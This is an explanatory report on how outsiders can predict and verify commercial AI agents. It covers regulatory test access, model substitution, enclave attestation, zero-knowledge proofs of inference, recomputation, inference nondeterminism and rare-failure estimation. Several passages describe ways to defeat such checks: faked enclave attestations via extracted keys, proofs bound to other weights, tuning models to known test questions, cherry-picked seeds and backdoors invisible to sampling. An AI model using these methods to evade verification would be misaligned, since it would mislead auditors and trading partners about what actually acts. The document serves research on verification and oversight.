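The European Commission has the broadest legal power. Under *Article 92* of the EU's AI Act, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to check that the developer complies with the Act or to investigate systemic risks. Developers who refuse access face fines. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, in force since 10 August, sets out what the Commission may demand, including source code, weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while it runs. Access may extend to everything the developer's own employees have.

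The Commission may also require the developer to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. This could matter because, as Casper and colleagues explain, a developer that knows the test questions can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

These powers would give almost any predictor the access it needs, but they apply to the companies that provide general-purpose models, and those companies might not have their customers' prompts. The Commission's outside experts must also keep business secrets confidential, so the regulation doesn't give anyone else a copy.

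The UK's AI Security Institute tested 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues, but it depends on voluntary agreements for access. In September 2026 it could not access Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Later that month, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share several new models with the institute until US authorities had tested them. By October the institute was testing the latest models again. In The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was confident that this would continue, but added that anyone who relies on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade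 Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety.

If Parliament closes that gap, it will have to decide what the institute can test. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* raises the choice between testing the base model alone and testing an agent with tools, credentials and network access. Testing the agent gives far more information about what it will do.

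The US also relies on agreements. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that by May 2026 the country's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often give the centre versions with weaker safeguards or none. These versions show what a determined misuser might get out of the model, but they are a poor guide to what the released model would refuse.

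An executive order of June 2026 added a second channel. The government now asks developers for up to 30 days of early access to models whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains. Other people learn little from this, since neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or even disclose who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) that the centre has a new name and no permanent head, and has stopped publishing its research.

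### Trading partners, ordinary users and imitations

The supplier who negotiates with the purchasing agent has none of these powers. Only the Commission can use its legal authority, and the voluntary agreements are with auditors and government institutes. The supplier, or an AI agent acting for it, sees the messages that the purchasing agent sends, much as an ordinary user sees a chatbot's replies. Both can ask questions and repeat them, but limits on the number of requests may keep them from collecting enough answers for reliable statistics.

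If the supplier knows which model the agent uses, it can try to build a stand-in by renting or downloading the same model and guessing the prompt. Open weights make this much easier, because the supplier can then run as many private tests as its hardware allows. But the supplier may not know the model. *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, released a model called Composer 2 in March 2026 and only later disclosed that it had built it on Kimi, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Even a customer who had guessed correctly would have had Kimi without Anysphere's additional training.

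The remaining option is to train an imitation. The imitator collects many of the target's replies and trains another model to give similar replies to the same prompts. This method, called distillation, doesn't use the original's weights, so Hurel and colleagues treat stealing a model and reconstructing its capabilities as separate security risks.

An imitation is an approximation because it is fitted only to the collected replies. Many different networks could give those replies and still differ on any other prompt. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 concerns a bribe, and the imitation gets all of those wrong and the rest right. It would agree with the original 99.9% of the time but be useless for finding out whether the original takes bribes. On subjects the collected prompts never covered, the imitation's replies depend on its own earlier training. A weight copy has no such gaps, since it computes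 the same function as the original on every input.

There is little public evidence on how closely an imitation of an AI system matches the original's behaviour. The House chairmen allege that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and reproduce their capabilities. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* describes the method as a way to replicate "certain capabilities", which is a much weaker claim than matching every choice. Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks* mentions a further concern that the imitations lack the originals' safety protections. If so, imitations reproduce capabilities better than restraint, and they would be least reliable for predicting how the original responds to requests it refuses. These are allegations, and neither article reports how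 often an imitation and its original make the same decision.

A rough imitation might still be enough for some purposes. The driver in Parfit's desert needs only about 53% accuracy, while Alice needs almost 86%. But a supplier can't tell how accurate its imitation is without comparing it with the original in the kind of situation the supplier cares about. If the supplier could observe the original there, it would hardly need the imitation.

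### Those who can predict and those who have to trust

In Kovařík and colleagues' example, the party that takes the risk also runs the test. In commercial AI, these are mostly different parties. The developer can run its model ten thousand times, but the supplier must decide whether to ship goods on the agent's promise. The roles are separate because the access that would let a stranger predict a model would also let a competitor learn from it. Charnock and colleagues warn that even token probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture.

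Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents independent evaluators as a way for the company to be publicly accountable without publishing information that is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an early result. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, and they also need some assurance that the models METR saw are the ones Anthropic runs.

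A trustworthy verdict could be enough, since Alice needs only a yes or a no. But METR assesses the risks of a developer's models and practices as a whole. Nobody with access has any reason to investigate whether one company's purchasing agent will pay for a particular shipment, except perhaps that company.

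## How can an outsider know that the model examined is the one that acts?

Bobble could share one program with Alice and run another on her account. Her test would then be accurate about a program that never handles her money. This substitution problem also affects people who rely on someone else's verdict, such as METR's.

Game theorists mostly assume that the program examined is the one that acts. In a program game, which Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, each player hands in a program instead of choosing an action, and the programs read each other before they act. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) applies the idea to companies that read each other's bylaws as well as to software. The simplest such program is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. With the payoffs from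 Frank's experiment, two players who hand in CliqueBot get $2 each. A player who switches to any other program gets at most $1, because the other player's CliqueBot then defects.

A player who could display CliqueBot and secretly run a program that always defects would get $3. The game's rules forbid this, because the program that runs is always the one the opponent read. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the assumption of full transparency. In its model, each program receives a belief about its opponent, which a fixed rule derives from the opponent's true program. If the rule gives the same belief for every program, the players are back in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma and both defect. The same happens if anyone can display any code, since a cheat can display CliqueBot as easily as an honest player.

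Customers of AI services send a request naming a model and get text back, but nothing in this exchange proves which model wrote the text, as *One Token Is Enough* (2026) points out. A provider can save money by using a smaller model, or by quantizing the right one, which means storing its weights with less precision. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found that answers from a reseller's "GPT-5" were statistically distinguishable from those of the official model. Providers can also change a model's answers by accident. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that a bug at Anthropic degraded its models' answers for weeks before anyone detected it.

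### Committing to a set of weights

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and finding a different file with that hash is meant to be infeasible. Bobble can publish the hash of its weights and give the weights to an auditor. The auditor computes the hash, checks that it matches the published one, tests the model and publishes a verdict that includes the hash.

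The hash takes very little computing and doesn't reveal the weights to the public. It shows that the auditor tested the file Bobble committed to. But Bobble can still run a different file, so the hash is useful only with evidence of which file produced a given action.

### Attestation in secure enclaves

Special hardware can supply that evidence. A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a computer that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. When the enclave starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software loaded into it and signs the result with a secret key. Before negotiating with the agent inside, a supplier checks that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer and that the hash matches the one the auditor approved. An AI model also needs a graphics processor, which produces its own signed report. *EnclaveX*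 (2026) describes how the verifier fetches the manufacturer's reference values for the processor's driver and firmware and checks the report against them.

An audit can also run inside an enclave. In the protocol of *Attestable Audits* (2025), the developer loads the model and the auditor loads the tests. The enclave runs the tests on the model, and the signed result goes into a public registry. Users can later check that they are talking to the model that passed. A prototype did this with Meta's Llama-3.1.

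Enclaves now slow a model down very little. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran a model with 229 billion parameters on the same machine with the protection on and off. The protection reduced its speed by about 1.5% on four processors and 3% on eight. But standard software not adapted to enclaves can lose 30 to 40% of its speed. Asad and Grunseid measured only speed and assumed that the enclaves were secure.

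The security has a serious gap when an attacker has physical access to the machine. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract signing keys from fully updated machines. With those keys, they could run AI software without protection and still pass Nvidia's check. Intel and AMD treat physical attacks as out of scope for their enclaves. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that designers gave up resistance to these attacks to keep overhead low.

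That is a reasonable choice for a bank that rents computers from a large cloud company and mainly fears hackers, but a bad one for the substitution problem, where the suspect is the agent's owner, who may also own the machine. A supplier should therefore give little weight to an attestation from a computer in Bobble's own office. An attestation from a third party's data centre is much better evidence, and some services now check where the hardware is.

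### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof of inference relies on mathematics instead of a chip manufacturer. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, similar to a hash. When it answers a request, it rewrites the whole computation as a system of equations and attaches a short proof that the answer satisfies them for the committed weights. The customer can check the proof without seeing the weights.

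Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain sumcheck, one of the main techniques that let a short proof cover billions of multiplications. Suppose the provider claims that 2ⁿ terms add up to a certain total. In each round the verifier sends a random number, and the provider has to reduce its claim to one about a sum half as long, so a sum of a billion terms takes only 30 rounds. A provider that started with a false total will almost certainly end with a false claim about a single value, which the verifier can check.

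The customer can check a proof in seconds or less, but producing it takes far more computing than the answer itself. Xia and colleagues collected the following figures, which come from different hardware and security levels:

| Proof system | Model | Parameters | Seconds of proving per token | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2 | 13 billion | 0.39 | One A100 graphics processor |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | 270 million | 0.69–0.94 | Ordinary server processors |
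| Attestable | Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 0.019 | One H100 graphics processor |

The zkLLM figure makes the system look faster than it would be in use, because the 803 seconds covers proving only a single pass over 2,048 tokens. A model needs a new pass for every token it writes, and Karvonen and colleagues note that proving a 2,000-token reply at that rate would take about 18 days. Newer systems avoid this by proving the whole reply at once. At Attestable's speed, a 500-token offer would take about ten seconds to prove, which is fast enough for most negotiations.

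A customer willing to accept a weaker guarantee can get one almost immediately. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to every intermediate value of the computation and then reveals only the values along a path through the network. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds, whereas proving with zkLLM takes 388 seconds for a model with 7 billion parameters. A single check might miss cheating, but if each check independently had a 10% chance of catching it, 44 checks would catch it 99% of the time.

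Gong, Liu and Li (2026) stress in *Hollow-LLM Attack* that even a perfect proof ties the answer only to the weights the provider committed to, not to the model it advertises. The customer therefore has to check that the auditor examined the same committed weights. The *NanoZK* (2026) protocol includes a step for comparing the commitment with the model's announced identity.

### Running the model again

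Someone who holds the weights can repeat the computation and compare the results. But two runs of the same model on the same input can differ slightly because of rounding, so a mismatch doesn't prove fraud.

Karvonen and colleagues get round this by using a random seed that both sides know. The verifier feeds the provider's finished text through its own copy of the model and works out which token the seed should have produced at each position. When the provider is honest, the two agree on more than 98% of tokens. Where they disagree, the verifier measures how far the provider's token was from being selected, and averages this over many tokens. In tests on models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, 300 tokens were enough to separate honest providers almost perfectly from those that had quantized the weights to 4 bits. Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The method is less sensitive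 when honest providers use a mixture of hardware. Under those conditions, the standard version could no longer reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 on the largest model.

Fixing the seed in advance also limits a form of cheating that matters in negotiations. If a company could choose the seed after seeing the results, it could run the approved model fifty times and send whichever message suited it best, and that message would still be a genuine output of the approved model.

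Checks on activations need less text. In TOPLOC, a method from early 2025, the provider records the 128 largest activations in the network's last hidden layer, and a verifier compares them with those it computes itself. Karvonen and colleagues compress the activations differently and can detect 4-bit quantization within two tokens. They found that TOPLOC's fixed threshold misses such small changes. Neither method shows that the model wrote the text, because a provider could have a person write it, then run it through the right model and hand over valid activations.

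*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows how to remove most of the uncertainty about rounding. If the provider records its hardware, its software versions and how many requests it processed together, a verifier can usually reproduce the numbers to the last bit. The check is then pass or fail, and the provider's model runs no slower. Some quantized models are an exception because their software adds numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya also built a program that reproduces the results of four types of Nvidia processor without using any of those processors.

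Recomputation happens after the action, when Alice's savings may already be gone. It can deter Bobble only if someone can make Bobble pay a penalty. Bobble gains $125,000 more by cheating than by cooperating, so if an auditor checks 5% of transactions and always recognises a substitute, the penalty has to exceed $2.5 million.

### Testing without the weights

A customer who can neither run the model nor get a proof can still compare samples of text. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collected about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from a service and from a trusted copy of the model it claimed to run. Their test checks whether answers from the same source resemble each other more than answers from different sources do. With a false alarm rate of 5%, it detected quantization and hidden watermarks in a median of 77.4% of trials. In the summer of 2024 they tested 31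 commercial services offering Llama models, for less than $1 each, and flagged 11, while chance alone would explain one or two.

Newer tests need shorter answers or look for subtler fraud. *One Token Is Enough* identifies models from the distribution of single-token answers to trivial prompts. *API-TAIL* (2026) is designed to expose providers that send only some of their requests to a cheaper model. It looks for individual answers that would be very unusual for the advertised model. Honest providers also change the answers, for example by adding a system prompt, which makes this fraud harder to detect.

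These tests work well against a provider that cheats routinely to save money, but they offer little protection against an owner who substitutes the model only once, for an important negotiation, because all the earlier samples would be genuine.

### A verified model in an agent that can change

Even if one of these methods proves which weights produced the purchasing agent's last message, the supplier still has to verify the agent's prompt, tools and permissions. An enclave can cover these if the attested software includes them. With a zero-knowledge proof, the company could commit to a secret prompt and prove that the agent is still using it. But the auditor's verdict would apply only to that prompt, so the company would need a new audit each time it changed the prompt.

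It is harder to know which model will act in the future. An attestation describes the software the enclave loaded, and a proof describes an answer the model has already given. The driver in Parfit's desert wants to know what the man will do at his front door tomorrow. If the man were an AI system, the driver could verify every weight tonight and the owner could still install a different model by morning. Most updates are made for innocent reasons. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) discusses services whose behaviour changes even though the provider considers them the same model throughout.

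Suppose a factory owner values a part at $100, and it costs a supplier $60 to make. The supplier can name a final price, so if it knows the owner's valuation, it will ask for just under $100. To prevent this, the owner deploys a purchasing agent whose payment tool rejects anything above $70, and runs it in an enclave so that the supplier can confirm the limit. If the owner could do nothing more, the supplier would ask for $70 and make a $10 profit, because it would sell nothing at a higher price.

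But the owner can replace the agent, at a cost of k in staff time and delay. If the supplier asks for a price d above $70, the owner gets nothing by refusing and 100 − d − k by replacing the agent and paying, so replacement is worthwhile whenever d is below 100 − k. With k at $5, the supplier can ask for just under $95, which leaves the owner hardly better off than with no deal. The limit of $70 is credible only if k is at least $30.

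The supplier may not know k. Suppose it is considering asking for $90 and believes that the owner will give in with probability r. Holding out earns it 30r dollars on average, compared with a sure $10, so it holds out if r is above one third. The supplier has learned everything about the agent through the enclave, but it still has to predict the owner, whom it can't run in a sandbox.

The owner could raise k by giving up control of updates, for instance with enclave software that accepts a new version only if an outside firm has signed it. But the owner could get around this by leaving the agent unchanged and starting a second copy with a limit of $100, or by telephoning the supplier. Removing the steering wheel commits a driver in Chicken because the driver has only one car, whereas a company can run any number of agents, and no attestation from one of them can show that the others don't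 exist.

### Commitments that outsiders enforce

Some commitments work without anyone reading the model. In escrow, a third party holds the money and releases it when an agreed event occurs, as in the version of Parfit's hitchhiker where the man can't withhold the reward. Similarly, Alice's bank could let Bobble's AI choose investments but refuse any transfer out of her account except Bobble's half of the profit. The AI could then no longer steal the money, whatever its weights or prompt, so Alice wouldn't need the $7,000 test. She averaged $16,250 with the test. With the restricted account she would get $25,000 minus the bank's fee, which is better as long as the fee is below $8,750.

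Escrow is good at guaranteeing payment, because the locked money is certain to be there for the supplier. It is much worse at enforcing a price limit, because the factory owner can still pay $90 out of another account. Enforcing the limit requires something that binds the whole company. A contract could impose a $30 penalty if the company pays more than $70 by any route, which has the same effect as raising k to $30. However, whoever is entitled to the penalty gets nothing if the sale falls through, so they would probably accept a few dollars to waive it.

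The commitment is stronger if the people who can enforce it have a reason to refuse to waive it. Suppose the company buys 1,000 of the parts from other suppliers at $70 each and has promised them the highest price it pays anyone. Paying this supplier $90 for one more part would then cost the company an extra $20,000 on the other parts. That holds whether the deal is made by any agent, any copy of an agent, or a person on the telephone. The supplier only needs to read the contracts and believe that a court would enforce them.

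Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain. They can hold money and pay it out according to their code. The network runs the same code that everyone can read, so the substitution problem largely disappears. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) points out that smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain can also inspect each other, as the players' programs do in Tennenholtz's games. Some contracts let their owner change the code later, which brings back the problem of updates. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) adds that such mechanisms introduce their own security risks.

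A smart contract also can't detect whether a lorry has delivered the parts, so somebody has to report the delivery. Courts and escrow agents have a milder form of this limitation, because they can act only on events they can establish. A payment is easy to establish, but if a purchasing agent promises not to use a supplier's confidential costs when it bargains with a rival, a breach may leave no trace outside the agent's own computation. The supplier then has to either predict whether the agent will keep its promise or decline to share the costs.

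## Does randomness make a copied model unpredictable?

Suppose a supplier obtains an exact copy of an AI purchasing agent, with the same weights, prompt and tools. The supplier runs the same negotiation between the copy and a rival supplier twice. The copy keeps the first supplier's confidential costs secret in one run but reveals them in the other, so a single run doesn't show what the original will do. Part of this variation is deliberate, because the software draws tokens at random. The rest comes from rounding errors, which can make a model answer the same question differently even without random draws.

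### Why the same input can give different text

The same prompt can produce different texts even at a temperature of zero, where the software always picks the token with the highest score. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports that a large Qwen3 model, given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at this setting, produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. They first differed at token 103, where 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

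This happens because computers keep only a limited number of digits. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1230, 1, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, each small number is lost to rounding and the total is 1230. If it adds in pairs, 1230 + 1 rounds to 1230, 4 + 4 makes 8, and their sum, 1238, rounds to 1240. Thinking Machines Lab added eight numbers in different orders and got 102 different totals, although the true sum is zero.

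When a language model gives different outputs for the same input, the cause usually isn't that the graphics processor's many cores add their results in whatever order they finish, although engineers often blame this. When Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same processor, the results were identical to the last bit.

The order of the additions depends on how many other people are using the server. A server processes requests in batches and divides the additions in whichever way is fastest for the size of the batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with rows of four numbers. Two cores share a single row and add its numbers in pairs, but when there are four rows, each core takes whole rows and adds from left to right. The row 1230, 1, 4, 4 would therefore come to 1240 on a quiet server and 1230 on a busy one.

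The content of the other requests doesn't seem to matter. In Cankaya's experiments, only their number affected the output, and separate processors of the same type gave identical results. Users can't see how busy the server is, so the variation looks random to them, but a predictor who knew the size of every batch could reproduce it.

A rounding difference rarely changes which token scores highest, but it can when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run of the same prompt on a different set-up, "have" led 46.65% to 46.64%.

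Once two runs differ by one token, they have different texts to continue. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, generated 512-token answers one at a time, then generated them again on a busy server. The two versions of an answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens. After the first mismatch, most pairs never again matched for more than a few tokens in a row.

### How often rounding changes a decision

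A predictor can treat "Queens, New York" and "New York City" as the same answer. Whether the agent accepts or refuses an offer matters much more. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server, and the final answers to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems (2.5%) changed. A test that was wrong 2.5% of the time would be far more accurate than Alice needs in her dealings with Bobble.

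Long reasoning makes a model's output more sensitive to hardware and batch size. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at a temperature of zero on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. For a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, the standard deviation was about 9 percentage points for the score on a set of 30 competition problems and about 9,000 tokens for the length of its answers. The scores of two models that answer without long reasoning varied by less than 2 points.

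A nine-point difference in score on 30 problems amounts to fewer than three problems. On 500 easier problems, the same reasoning model's score varied by about 1 point, although more than 90% of its answers differed somewhere in their wording. Scores understate the variation in individual decisions, because newly correct answers can cancel out newly wrong ones. Still, rounding seems to be a serious obstacle mainly when an agent reasons at length and the decision is close. A predictor can then treat rounding as another source of randomness and average over several runs.

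Some apparent randomness comes from changes in the prompt. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, noticed that the standard template for one Llama model inserts the current date into the prompt. When their tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of prompts gave diverging answers for this reason alone. A supplier that tests its copy on Monday and negotiates on Tuesday would have the same problem unless it set the copy's clock to Tuesday.

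### Deterministic serving in 2026

Thinking Machines Lab proposed rewriting the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on a graphics processor. A batch-invariant kernel adds a request's numbers in the same order no matter how many other requests are in the batch. With these kernels, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical. The new kernels were slower, and a smaller model took 42 seconds to answer 1,000 requests instead of 26.

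Another remedy is to keep more digits. Most models calculate with 16-bit numbers. When Yuan and colleagues switched to 32 bits, the reasoning model's texts diverged on 2.2% of the 500 problems, down from over 90%. But this doubles the memory and time a model needs. A compromise that stores the weights in 16 bits and calculates in 32 kept that figure below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than full 32-bit operation.

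By 2026, anyone running an open-weight model could have deterministic output. vLLM, one of the most widely used serving programs, offers batch invariance as a setting on recent Nvidia, AMD and Intel hardware, and SGLang has a similar mode. In January, Gond and colleagues thought people used these modes largely for debugging and verification. One likely reason is that a single customer's request for deterministic output slows down everyone else's requests. In SGLang, 11 simultaneous requests produced a total of 931 tokens a second in the normal mode, but 415 when one of them had to be deterministic.

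The slowdown from making output deterministic has shrunk quickly since then. Gond and colleagues let the server generate tokens at full speed, then recheck recent ones in a batch of fixed shape and roll back if they don't match. More than half of the requests needed no rollback. Zhao and colleagues pad the batch to the same size at every step, so the order of addition should stay the same. Xin and colleagues keep the fast kernels and hold constant only the few choices that normally depend on the batch. In their measurements, this method takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as normal operation, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for existing deterministic modes.

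A mode labelled deterministic may still produce varying results. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared the raw token scores from four deterministic configurations of vLLM and SGLang bit by bit, while varying the batch and how the software divided up the text. Three configurations matched in every comparison on a Llama model, but all four failed on a Gemma model. Qin and colleagues then built an engine with a machine-checked proof of determinism, and it passed all 5,488 of their comparisons. Most such mismatches are too small to change a token, so they would rarely mislead a supplier about a price.

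There seem to be no public figures on how many commercial services run deterministically. Thinking Machines Lab wrote in 2025 that almost none did. OpenAI introduced a seed setting in 2023 to make output more repeatable, but its documentation commits only to a "best effort". Microsoft's guide to the same feature says that some variation is "not uncommon" even when all the settings match. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user complains that the company's newer interface has no seed setting.

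Developers have their own reason to want determinism, which is to keep training stable. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, and a training program then recalculates the probability of each token to adjust the weights. If the two calculations round differently, training can collapse. Xin and colleagues saw this happen in a standard training run, while a run with matching arithmetic stayed stable. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese open-weight model, describes batch-invariant kernels for both training and use, with minimal loss of speed. Services that adopt such kernels to help training will also be easier to simulate.

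These methods generally assume the same type of processor. A supplier with a copy may have an older machine than the purchasing company, and different generations of processor round numbers differently. Cooper and colleagues wrote kernels that gave identical results on three generations of Nvidia hardware for the linear layers, which do most of a model's arithmetic. These kernels ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as the 16-and-32-bit compromise, which gave different results on different generations. But the company would have to choose to run its agent this way, since a supplier can't control the arithmetic on someone else's server.

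### Predicting the random draws

Ordinary software doesn't use true chance when it samples a model's output at temperatures above zero. It uses a formula to generate a long series of numbers between 0 and 1 from a starting number called the seed. Suppose the model gives "accept" a probability of 90% and "refuse" 10%. The software picks "accept" if the next number is below 0.9 and "refuse" otherwise. If the next number is 0.93, a predictor who knows the seed can calculate that number and predict that the agent will refuse.

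Seeded prediction works on a busy server only if each request has its own series of random numbers. If the numbers belong to positions in the batch, a request that moves to another position gets different numbers, so Zhao and colleagues tie them to the request. Xin and colleagues also fixed the seeds, and exactly replayed the output of models with up to 70 billion parameters, even when other requests shared the server. Rounding errors have little effect on a seeded prediction. If they move the probability of "accept" from 90% to 90.1%, the decision changes only when the random number falls between 0.9 and 0.901, which happens on average once in 1,000 draws.

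Someone with a copy of the agent, the seed and the full input can run a pure-strategy simulation, which reveals the action the agent will take. But the agent's owner can easily prevent this by keeping the seed secret, choosing it after the test, or taking random numbers from a physical device that has no seed. The copy then allows only a mixed-strategy simulation, which reveals the probability of each action.

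*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with rock-paper-scissors. Bob sends a robot that plays each move with a probability of one third. With pure-strategy simulation, Alice learns the robot's next move and wins every time. Mixed-strategy simulation shows her only that the three moves are equally likely, which doesn't help her. If Bob instead has one robot that always plays rock, one that always plays paper and one that always plays scissors, and rolls a die to decide which to send, either kind of simulation reveals his move, because Alice examines the robot after the die has landed.

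The same applies if a company picks at random between a tough prompt and a lenient one each morning. A supplier who copies the agent at noon gets the prompt picked that morning, whatever happens to the seed.

### Estimating probabilities from repeated runs

A predictor without the seed can still run the copy many times with different seeds and count. As Bell and colleagues point out, this works even when nobody can extract the probabilities from the code. If the agent does something with probability p, the share of n independent runs in which it does so will fall within

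1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

of p about 95% of the time. For an agent that accepts an offer half the time, 100 runs give its probability to within about 10 percentage points and 10,000 runs to within 1. Each extra digit of precision takes 100 times as many runs.

The runs have to be independent. If the agent runs at a temperature of zero on a deterministic server, 10,000 runs of one prompt all produce the same output. The first run shows what the agent does with that prompt, and the rest add no information about that prompt or any other.

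The probability of a behaviour is harder to estimate when the behaviour never appears. Suppose the supplier runs n negotiations and the copy never leaks its costs. If the true probability of a leak is p, the chance of seeing no leaks is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is roughly e^(−pn) when p is small. This falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So n runs without a leak give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on p, which statisticians call the rule of three.

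| Runs without a leak | 95% upper bound on the rate | Leaks in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

The last column shows the worst case that the test can't exclude, though the true rate may be zero. But to be 95% confident that the chance of any leak in a million uses is below 5%, a tester would need about 58 million runs without a leak.

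A supplier with one contract at stake can stop after 3,000 runs, because a risk of one in 1,000 is smaller than many others it takes in business. But at that rate, the company that deploys the agent in a million negotiations a year might face 1,000 lawsuits. The rule also applies only to the situation the tester ran, and real inputs may differ from the test inputs.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from smaller samples

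The simplest way to estimate the probability of a rare behaviour without waiting for it to happen is to read the copy's token probabilities. If a leak consists of one particular sentence, the predictor can feed the copy that sentence and multiply the probabilities of its tokens. A sentence of twenty tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about one in a million, and calculating this takes one run instead of millions. But an agent could leak the same costs in thousands of different wordings, so the probability of one sentence is only a lower bound on the probability of a leak.

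A copy also lets the predictor start from the middle of a run. Suppose the agent can leak the costs only after it opens the supplier's file. It opens the file in one negotiation in 1,000 and then leaks the costs one time in 1,000, which makes one leak per million negotiations overall. The predictor runs 20,000 negotiations and finds about 20 in which the agent opens the file. It saves the agent's state each time the file is opened and continues from each saved state 500 times with new random seeds. These 10,000 continuations should contain about ten leaks, so the predictor gets a rough estimate of a one-in-a-million risk from 30,000 runs. The method fails if the predictor watches the wrong step. For instance, if the agent can also learn the costs from an old e-mail, the estimate leaves out every leak that starts there.

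Over a million uses, the inputs vary as well, and most of the danger may come from a few of them. A tester can measure the probability of a leak for each of 1,000 prompts and see how the highest probability grows as more prompts are included. Suppose the highest is about one in a million among 10 prompts, one in 100,000 among 100, and one in 10,000 among all 1,000. If the trend continues, the worst of a million prompts would cause a leak one time in ten.

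Engineers reason in the same way when they estimate the size of a once-in-1,000-years flood from a century of river levels. Both methods assume that unseen extremes follow the pattern of observed ones. A backdoor violates that assumption, because the model's responses to prompts without the trigger show no sign of it.

### How private randomness can destroy trust

Kovařík and colleagues show that an owner's refusal to share the seed can matter a great deal, because knowing a model's exact probabilities is not always as good as predicting exactly what it will do. In their trust game, Bob's robot offers to invest $100,000 for Alice. The table gives Alice's payoff and then Bob's, in thousands of dollars.

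| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Full trust | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Walk out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Alice can test the robot for $2,000. If the test reveals exactly what the robot will do, the game works like the earlier one with Bobble. In the equilibrium with testing, Bob sends a thief 2% of the time, Alice averages $17,600 and Bob averages $20,000.

Now suppose the test reveals only the probability c that the robot will cooperate. Once Alice has the result, the $2,000 is gone whatever she does, so she trusts the robot whenever 20c − 100(1 − c) is at least zero. This happens when c is at least 5/6, or about 83.3%.

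Bob can work this out too. A robot that always cooperates earns him $20,000 if Alice trusts it. One that cooperates 83.3% of the time still passes her test and earns him $33,333 on average, so he has no reason to send one that cooperates more often. But at 83.3%, Alice gains nothing on average by trusting the robot, so paying for the test leaves her with a loss and she does better not to test. Bob then has no reason to send anything but a robot that steals, so Alice walks out and both get nothing.

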